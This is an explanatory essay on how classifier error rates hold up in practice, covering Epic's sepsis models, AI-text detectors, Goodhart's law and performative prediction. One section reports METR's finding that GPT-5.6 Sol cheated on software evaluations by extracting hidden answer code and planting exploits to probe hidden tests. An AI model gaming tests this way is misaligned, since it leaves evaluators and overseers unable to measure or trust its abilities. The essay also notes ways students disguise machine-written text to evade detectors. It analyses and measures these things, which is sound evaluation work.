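### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Medicine has the best-documented example. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that gives every hospital patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

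Epic's evidence for its sepsis model looked solid. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic's internal documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model retrospectively in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

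The sepsis model caught 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert for 6,128 of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, a false-positive rate of 17%. The likelihood ratio of an alert was therefore only about 2, and 12% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Doctors had often acted without the model's help, and only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received antibiotics in good time.

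Part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis, not from differences between their patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, so a hospital that wants early warnings needs the Michigan figure. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

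*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests at other hospitals, so in at least one test it ranked patients slightly worse than chance. This is an extreme case of a common pattern. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that performance often looks excellent in the development data but much lower in separate data, even from the same population. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) went further, titling a paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

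### The second version, at five health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new model that each health system can tune on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and this time Epic's figures held up fairly well. The new model outperformed the old one at every site. The table shows the new model's results when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

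| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUCs are good at every site, but a hospital could not safely use another hospital's threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. At equal sensitivity, Michigan's false-positive rate is about four times MetroHealth's. Some of this variation may come from the tuning, which in effect gave each site its own classifier, and some may come from differences between the patients. The model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of specialist referral centres, where patients tend to be sicker and sepsis often begins later in the stay.

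The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

A further test shows how much the AUC depends on the analyst's choice of patients and definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, with its alerts hidden from the doctors. The same scores had an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

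Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for three quarters of the sepsis cases. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and they were probably easy for the model to score low, which raises the overall AUC without helping a doctor decide about someone sick enough to admit. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases with a false-positive rate of 19%, and about one alert in nine was correct.

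Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over their study period of nearly six months, so a rate doesn't always go out of date quickly. But users need to know which version a rate describes. Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using the second version. More than 100 still used the first, and the figures for the second version don't apply to their patients.

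### Non-native writers and the detectors of 2023

AI-text detectors can wrongly flag one group of writers far more often than another. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, and about 5% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

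The likely cause was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the ith word before seeing it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, because language models favour probable words, and many early detectors relied on this. But someone writing in a second language, with a smaller vocabulary, also tends to choose probable words.

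Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT change the essays' wording. When it gave the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, the average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is ambiguous on its own, because the detectors may have been correctly flagging text that ChatGPT had rewritten. But ChatGPT had also rewritten the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those far less often than the originals, so word choice does seem to have driven the verdicts.

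The study is small, and the two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, while the American essays were by schoolchildren answering different questions. Most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Liang and colleagues listed the sample size and the old models among their limitations. A gap of 56 points is too large to be due to chance, but the study measured it only for those detectors and essays.

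Turnitin disputed that its own detector had the problem. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. Turnitin was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because a short text gives any detector less evidence. The paper also notes that people have reported similar mistakes with autistic writers, though the evidence for this is so far anecdotal.

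Independent data also suggest that the best-known detectors have improved a great deal. The average for a whole population limits how bad the rate can be for any group in it:

FPR(group) ≤ FPR(everyone) / the group's share of the texts

Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero labelled at most 0.4% of admissions essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". If international applicants wrote at least a tenth of those essays, GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 4% of theirs. That is still a serious rate for a disciplinary process, but it is far below 61%. When "mixed" verdicts are included, the overall rate was as high as 1.6%, which raises the limit for international applicants to 16%. International applicants are also not quite the same group as non-native speakers, and they may have had help with their essays.

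People still use the older and open-source tools, and researchers still study them. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers, but not Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin. Anyone who reads that "AI detectors" are or aren't biased should check which ones the researchers tested. Karr and colleagues found that current detectors often flag text that AI has edited, which is a separate risk for people who use AI to translate or polish their English.

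### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. All predated 2022, so almost certainly none came from a language model.

Epoch AI generated the machine-written texts with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read five passages by one author and wrote a new piece in the same style, then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain prompt a few words long. This produced 297 passages of each kind. Only a verdict of "AI" counted as a detection.

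| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Style imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

These are very good results for ordinary use. Two detectors flagged no human writing as AI-generated, and all three detected at least 99% of the text that came from a plain prompt. GPTZero was one of the two, even though Epoch AI describes it as relying partly on perplexity, the measure behind the errors of 2023. But the human writing came from well-known writers, the people least likely to have the limited vocabulary that caused those errors.

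Error rates vary with the kind of text, even within this one test. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction passages, compared with about 1% of the human-written blog posts and scientific texts. Fiction accounted for 16 of its 19 false positives. A fiction editor and a scientific journal editor should therefore trust its flags to different degrees.

Miss rates vary even more. Pangram missed 1% of AI imitations of an author's style in fiction and 25% in scientific prose, including 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Miss rates also depend on whether a "mixed" verdict counts as catching a machine-written passage. If it does, Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations falls from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Epoch AI did not test other ways to escape a detector, such as using paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

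Because Pangram misses some machine-written text, a clean result does not prove human authorship. Suppose a scientific text is equally likely to have been written by a human or a machine. If the only plausible alternative to a human author is a machine given a plain prompt, which Pangram caught in all 297 attempts, a clean result lowers the probability of machine writing to about 1% or less. If the alternative is a style imitation, which Pangram misses a quarter of the time, the probability is still 20%.

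### What zero errors can prove

No false positives in 495 passages doesn't mean that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the passages are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of r at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − r) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, log(1 − r) is close to −r, so

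r ≈ 3/n

For 495 passages, the bound is 3/495, or 0.6%. The same rule gives the bound of about 1% mentioned earlier for the 306 old abstracts. For very small samples, the rule's result is slightly too high. For ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

The rule assumes that each passage is a fresh chance for the detector to fail, but Epoch AI took five passages from each author and points out that they are not fully independent. If a detector mistakes one page of someone's prose for a machine's, it may well do the same with the next. Suppose n passages come in groups of m per author, and let ρ measure how alike the detector's errors are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective number of passages is then

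n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between results on passages by the same author, is 0, the test contains 495 independent passages and the upper bound on the error rate is 3/495, or about 0.6%. If ρ is 0.25, the test is equivalent to about 250 independent passages and the bound is 1.2%. If ρ is 1, it is equivalent to only 99, one for each author, and the bound is about 3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no errors, so a cautious reader who wants to know how often a detector would fail on a new author should use 3%, five times the bound for independent passages. The true rate may be far lower.

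Confirming a very low error rate requires a very large test. To confirm Pangram's claimed rate of 0.0041%, the classifier would have to make no errors on about 73,000 independent human-written documents. Epoch AI's result is compatible with that rate, but also with one a hundred times higher.

### Nearly ten thousand human documents

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., November 2026) reports a larger test, which pooled 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and other writing. The test covered Pangram 4.1 and general-purpose language models, which were asked who had written each text. Of 9,687 English documents by human authors, Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts.

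Pangram made no false-positive errors and Gemini made one. If the documents are independent, the upper bound on Pangram's false-positive rate is about 0.03% by the rule of three. Gemini's is about 0.05%, because a single error raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7. A difference of one error is therefore no reason to prefer either, and Desai and colleagues also say that errors this rare don't allow a ranking.

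The researchers arrived at the 9,687 documents by removing 2,002 others from the human set. They excluded all non-English text, along with dubious material such as machine-translated spam and old web snippets with AI-written summaries attached. This was reasonable, since a flag on machine-translated text isn't clearly false. But the result therefore applies to clean English text, and someone who screens web pages will also encounter plenty of the kinds of text that were excluded.

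Pangram did worse on one small group of texts, 50 stories that people had written in their own words from a language model's ideas. It misclassified the prose of two of them, an error rate of 4%, but with so few stories the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Many students now ask a chatbot for ideas and then write the essay themselves. If the same error rate held for them, a detector with a nearly perfect record on fully human text would still wrongly flag some of their essays as machine-written.

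Recent writing is harder to judge. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. Pangram labelled 812 of them human, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of those, or about four. Other leading models flagged as many as 5%. Nobody can verify who wrote the articles, so these flags may be false positives or AI-written articles that Pangram missed. The comparison also can't show Pangram's own false positives, because it included only articles that Pangram had labelled human.

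Two of the paper's twelve authors work for the companies whose products had the two best records on human text, one for Pangram Labs and the other for Google DeepMind. That is a reason to want replication, but not to dismiss the paper, which used public datasets and has mostly university authors. Epoch AI's independent test also supports its findings.

Another risk with public datasets is that a detector may have been trained on the test documents. To check for this, the researchers tested the detectors on 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorisation probably explains little of the result.

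### Measuring the rate on known negatives

Users can measure a classifier's false-positive rate on their own sample. They need only texts from the population they care about that certainly don't belong to the class. For text detectors, anything from that population written before language models came into general use will do. The NeurIPS organisers did this on a small scale when they ran Pangram on papers from 2022.

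Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, scored 5.1 million pages saved between 2019 and 2026 to find out how much of the web contains AI-generated text. Their main detector was a small model that Pangram has released for anyone to run. They set its English threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard benchmark, then checked it on the pages saved before January 2022, where almost any flag had to be false.

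Based on the benchmark, one detector should have had a false-positive rate of 1% at the threshold used. The actual rate was 4.5% on pages in English only and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, and Visokay and colleagues think the detector was often reacting to page templates instead of the writing.

An error of this size can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the detector flags 30% of the bilingual pages in a later year and catches 72% of the machine-written ones. The base-rate formula from the previous section then gives a machine-written share of 41% with the benchmark's false-positive rate of 1%, but about 3% with the measured rate of 28.5%.

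The researchers also ran the commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. The free model had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, but not those two. A user who knew only that both products come from Pangram could expect either almost no false accusations or one for every 13 pages. Pangram 4's low rate may not hold for other kinds of writing. When "mixed" verdicts are counted as flags, as they were for the web pages, Pangram's false-positive rate on the old admissions essays was at least 1.4%. The essays may have been tested with a different version of Pangram, but they are also a very different population from web pages.

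A university could run the same kind of check on essays its own students submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The essays should come from the same courses and types of assignment, with only one from each student so that the errors are as independent as possible. The university should test the classifier version and threshold it intends to use. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.5%, it needs about 600 essays if none are flagged, or about 950 if one is. It needs that many from each group it wants to check separately, such as students who write in a second language. Few departments have that many archived essays, but a large university might.

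Tests on old essays can't show how a detector performs on current writing. Students who read chatbot prose every day may pick up its habits, which a test on essays from 2021 would miss. Essays written this year under supervision would be a better test of this, although they tend to be shorter and rougher than coursework. Epoch AI warns that the vendor can also change the detector without notice, so the university would have to repeat the test after each update.

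Measuring sensitivity requires texts that a machine certainly wrote, so known negatives can't be used for it. Visokay and colleagues had to take such texts from benchmarks, and found that the free model had been trained on part of one benchmark. The model appeared to detect 90% of fully machine-written English text when that benchmark was included, but only about 73% when it was excluded.

### How far the recent results reach

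The table uses three of the upper bounds above as the false-positive rate of a detector that catches 97% of machine-written essays, and gives the probability that a flag is right in each case.

| Evidence that applies to the essay | Upper bound on false positives | Flag right if 5% are machine-written | Flag right if 0.5% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,687 independent documents, no errors | 0.03% | 99% | 94% |
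| 495 independent passages, no errors | 0.6% | 89% | 45% |
| 99 authors, no errors | 3% | 63% | 14% |

The top row is a reasonable starting point for a native speaker's essay in ordinary English prose, written without AI and checked with the same version of Pangram. Dismissing a flag in that case because detectors don't work would be wrong. A student's representative who quotes the 61% from 2023 against such a flag is using a different classifier's error rate. A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged Epic's second model by the first one's results in Michigan.

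The 0.03% bound in the top row may not hold for a bilingual student's lab report, or for an essay that someone wrote in her own words from a chatbot's outline. Testing more documents of the kinds already in the datasets would lower the bound only for those kinds. The bound for untested kinds of writing is unknown, and a lecturer who uses 0.03% anyway is assuming that the student writes like the people in the datasets.

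## What happens to a score when people or systems adapt to it

A detector's error rates can also change because people know about the detector. Once a score decides who gets a place or faces a hearing, people have a reason to change whatever affects it, often without changing what it is meant to measure. A student who learns that her university screens essays can stop using a chatbot, or keep using it and disguise the result.

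### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular wording

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with incomes had been most stable. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reproduced on a blog, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant this as a humorous throwaway line and based it on a limited set of observations.

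Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities, not coincidences, and that these regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A new target changes those institutions.

The social scientist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He cited a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what pupils had learned and the teaching got worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell arguably made the point before Goodhart.

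The version that people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, not either man's. She was adapting Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Goodhart said only that regularities "tend" to collapse, a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

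### Extreme scores without any gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways pressure on a proxy can separate it from the goal. The simplest, which they call regressional, doesn't require anyone to respond to the score.

Suppose a panel awards scholarships on an essay score S, which is the sum of a student's true ability V and an error E:

S = V + E

The error covers everything else that moves the score, such as a lucky topic or a generous marker. Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal curve centred on zero, so that zero is average. Then the expected ability of a student who scores s is

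E[V | S = s] = s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where E[ ] stands for the average and var for the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting V from S, which is the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Because V and E are independent, the covariance is var(V), and the variance of S is var(V) + var(E). With normal variables, this line gives the exact average at every score.

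If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a student who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5. This gap arises even though nobody has cheated, because a panel that selects extreme scores selects good luck along with ability. If the student took a second test with a fresh error, her expected score would be 1.5. Similarly, if a university tries twenty detectors on a small sample and buys the one with the fewest errors, that detector will probably have a higher error rate in use, because it did better than the others partly by luck.

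Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because any imperfect score will overstate ability at the top, but a panel that knows the two variances can shrink the scores by the right amount. Shrinking doesn't change the order, since a score of 3 still indicates more ability than a score of 2. With normal errors, top scorers are therefore still the best choice, though they are less able than their scores suggest.

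That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. Under a power law, huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so. If the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the goal, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

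As a cruder example, suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals ability for 999 essays in 1,000, while a software fault adds 10 points to the remaining one. A student who scores 3 almost certainly has an ability of 3, but one who scores 10 is almost certainly an average student whose essay triggered the fault, so the panel should prefer the student who scored 3.

### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

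In the extremal mechanism, selecting on a score picks out cases so unusual that the score's old relationship to what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Suppose the true mark for an exam answer is 10x − x², where x is the answer's length in hundreds of words. Developers who have seen only answers of up to 200 words could fit the rule 8x, which is never off by more than one mark in that range. If they then use the rule to pick the best answers from a pool with much longer ones, it predicts a mark of 80 for a 1,000-word answer whose true mark is zero.

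Here the developers' formula was too simple, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the relationship between a score and what it measures can also change beyond some point. A text-matching score might track copying over most of its range, but a 100% match often means that a student uploaded the same essay twice. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sharp and ordinary cases may give no warning of it.

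Causal failures arise when someone tries to raise a score instead of only using it to choose between options. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimising a chatbot for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better, because length was only a by-product of being informative.

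*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of their grade will depend on how many questions they ask. The pupils then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. Even honest coaching can weaken a measure. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, two tests give correlated results partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, the pupils differ less in it, and the correlation between the tests is likely to fall.

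The adversarial mechanism involves a second party with its own aims, such as the Texarkana contractors or a student who runs a chatbot's essay through software that disguises it. Even a simple change can work. In Epoch AI's test, a request to imitate a particular author got 10% of the passages past Pangram.

### Honest writers adapt too

Students who do their own writing also have reasons to adapt. To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI* describes Miles Pulvers, a student at Northeastern University in Boston, who says he never uses AI to write essays but runs every one through a detector before submitting it. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who had always written her own work but began running drafts through AI tools to see how likely a detector was to flag them, then adjusted them in response.

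In another case from TechSpot, a checker on a school laptop rated an essay about a Kurt Vonnegut story "18% AI-written". The score dropped to zero when the student replaced "devoid" with "without". One substitution in one unnamed checker is weak evidence for TechSpot's claim that this is typical of current detectors, but the case shows why a student might come to believe that plainer words are safer.

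It is unclear how many honest students change their prose to avoid being flagged. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a YouGov poll which found that three quarters of UK students who use AI feel stressed about wrongful flags. Studiosity, a student support company, commissioned the poll. It measured worry, not rewriting, and the figure excludes students who don't use AI. A student claims in an opinion piece on GovTech that most students run their own work through checkers, but that is one writer's impression.

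Adaptation can make a flag more or less informative, depending on who adapts. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written essays and 1% of human-written ones, and half of the honest students check their drafts and rewrite them until they pass. The false-positive rate falls to 0.5%. If nobody else did this, the likelihood ratio would double from 90 to 180, and a flag would be stronger evidence of machine writing than before.

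But students who used a machine have more to fear from a flag. If nine tenths of them also rewrite until they pass, sensitivity falls to 9% and the likelihood ratio to 18. At a base rate of 5%, the probability that a flag is right drops from 83% to 49%. A clean result is then almost useless, because it lowers the probability of machine writing only from 5% to 4.6%.

### When decisions change the training data

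Adaptation can also affect the next version of a classifier through its training data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes several feedback loops of this kind. In one, decisions based on the classifier change the outcomes that developers later use for training. In another, those decisions determine which cases enter the training data, as when a benefits office investigates only the claims its classifier flagged.

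Here is an invented example. A college forecasts the percentage of a group of students who will drop out, and provides tutoring in proportion to the forecast. Without tutoring, 40% would leave. Each percentage point in the forecast f buys enough tutoring to cut the dropout rate y by half a point:

y = 40 − 0.5f

The first version was trained on data from years without tutoring, so it forecasts that 40% of students will leave. The college responds with a lot of tutoring, and only 20% leave. Developers retrain on that year's data, the forecast falls to 20%, the college cuts back the tutoring, and 30% leave. With each retraining the forecast changes again, to 30%, 25% and then 27.5%, and it eventually settles at about 26.7%, where the forecast and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that the predictions are calibrated against the outcomes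 that follow from acting on them.

That well-calibrated 26.7% already includes the effect of the tutoring that the forecast triggers, but a new administrator could easily mistake it for the students' underlying risk. If she decided that the risk was moderate and cancelled the tutoring, 40% would leave.

Retraining may never produce a stable forecast. If the tutoring were twice as effective, so that y = 40 − f, a forecast of 40% would lead to no dropouts. A model retrained on that year alone would then forecast zero, the college would withdraw the tutoring, and 40% would leave again. Retraining on only the latest year would repeat this cycle forever. Averaging all past years would end it, because the average of 40% and zero is 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to a dropout rate of 20%.

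In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a much more general result about "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Any such algorithm converges to a stable equilibrium however the population responds, although the equilibrium may involve choosing at random among several models. They think this helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback.

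A stable forecast can still do harm. Suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers with a higher forecast of default, and the extra cost raises their default rate to 10 + 0.5f per cent, where f is the forecast in per cent. The forecast settles at 20%, which is accurate but twice the 10% default rate there would have been without it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as just a restatement of Goodhart's law. These examples support the warning, because neither the students nor the borrowers were trying to manipulate a score.

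### Three time horizons from one set of runs

AI systems can also raise a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

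METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another case, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these runs.

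| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour in the runs was the same.

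Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheats relies on an assumption. Suppose the model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators leave those runs out. The 30% is too low if the model could have solved the task honestly in some of the runs where it cheated. The 70% measures its ability to pass the test by any means, which a security team might want to know, but not its skill at software work. Evaluators who report the 50% are assuming that the four runs would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate as the other six. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

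The confidence interval around 11.3 hours, which runs from 5 to 40 hours, covers only the uncertainty that remains once someone has chosen a scoring rule. Both of the other estimates lie outside it, and a reader who sees only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" wouldn't know that another rule could multiply the figure. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, but 270 hours would be an enormous jump.

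METR used evidence from outside the test to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol really was. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This approach seems sensible, though OpenAI had supplied the benchmark results. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

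### Metrics that survive pressure

Optimising a proxy can serve the real goal, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, which allows only for harm, is too strong. A supervised typing test stays useful however badly the candidates want the job, because the easiest way to do better on it is to become a better typist. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi note in *On the strength of Goodhart's law* that researchers have developed formal ways to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy helps from cases where it does harm.

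Goodhart himself has worked on scores that take manipulation into account. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a model trained on honest data and then used on people who can alter their data at a known cost. For some kinds of cost, the builder can work out how people would respond to each candidate formula and choose the one that predicts best after they respond.

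Faking a feature can change the ranking when it costs some applicants more than others. Suppose each extra unit of a measured feature is worth w to an applicant, and faking m units costs her cm²/2. She will fake units until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens at m = w/c. If w is 6 and c is 2 for everyone, all applicants add three units, the ranking stays the same, and the builder can subtract three. But if c is 6 for applicants who cannot afford coaching, they add only one unit, and the coached applicants gain two units on them without being any better. A builder who doesn't know who had coaching cannot correct for this.

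Combining several imperfect measures, as Manheim recommends, can also help. The average of four measures with independent errors has a quarter of the error variance of one. If ability and error have equal variances on each measure, the regression formula gives an expected ability of 2.4 for an average score of 3, compared with 1.5 for a score of 3 on a single measure. This gain depends on the errors being independent. Manheim warns that testing pupils in more subjects does not prevent cheating if they can cheat in all of them, and a second detector adds little if the same disguising software defeats both.

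Manheim's other suggestions also have drawbacks. Secret metrics are harder to game, but people gradually work out what they contain. Choosing the weights at random, or after everyone has acted, also makes gaming harder, but participants may find it unfair. A limited standard, such as a pass mark, puts less pressure on a metric than a reward that keeps growing with the score. Regular checks on behaviour can catch problems that the designers didn't foresee. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test.

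Goodhart's law is a good guide when the stakes are high, people can find out what raises the score, and faking it is easier than improving what it measures, but a poor one when faking is hard or an auditor is likely to notice it. Text detectors in universities are vulnerable on all these counts. The stakes can include a degree, students can test drafts at home, and rewording an essay takes much less effort than writing one. A university could keep its choice of detector secret, but then an accused student would struggle to challenge the evidence. The same detector may be far more reliable in a survey of old web pages, because the people who wrote them had no reason to write with it in mind.

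## Whether human review improves on the score

The usual remedy for an unreliable score is to have a person check it. This improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the score in the cases where they overrule it. Seventy years of research gives reason to doubt that they are, because in many fields a simple formula predicts better than trained experts. An expert who overrules the formula may therefore add more errors than she removes.

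### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by experts weighing up information about a person in their heads with predictions made by putting that information into a formula. He found about 20 studies that had tried both. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), although one of these results depends on a rescoring.

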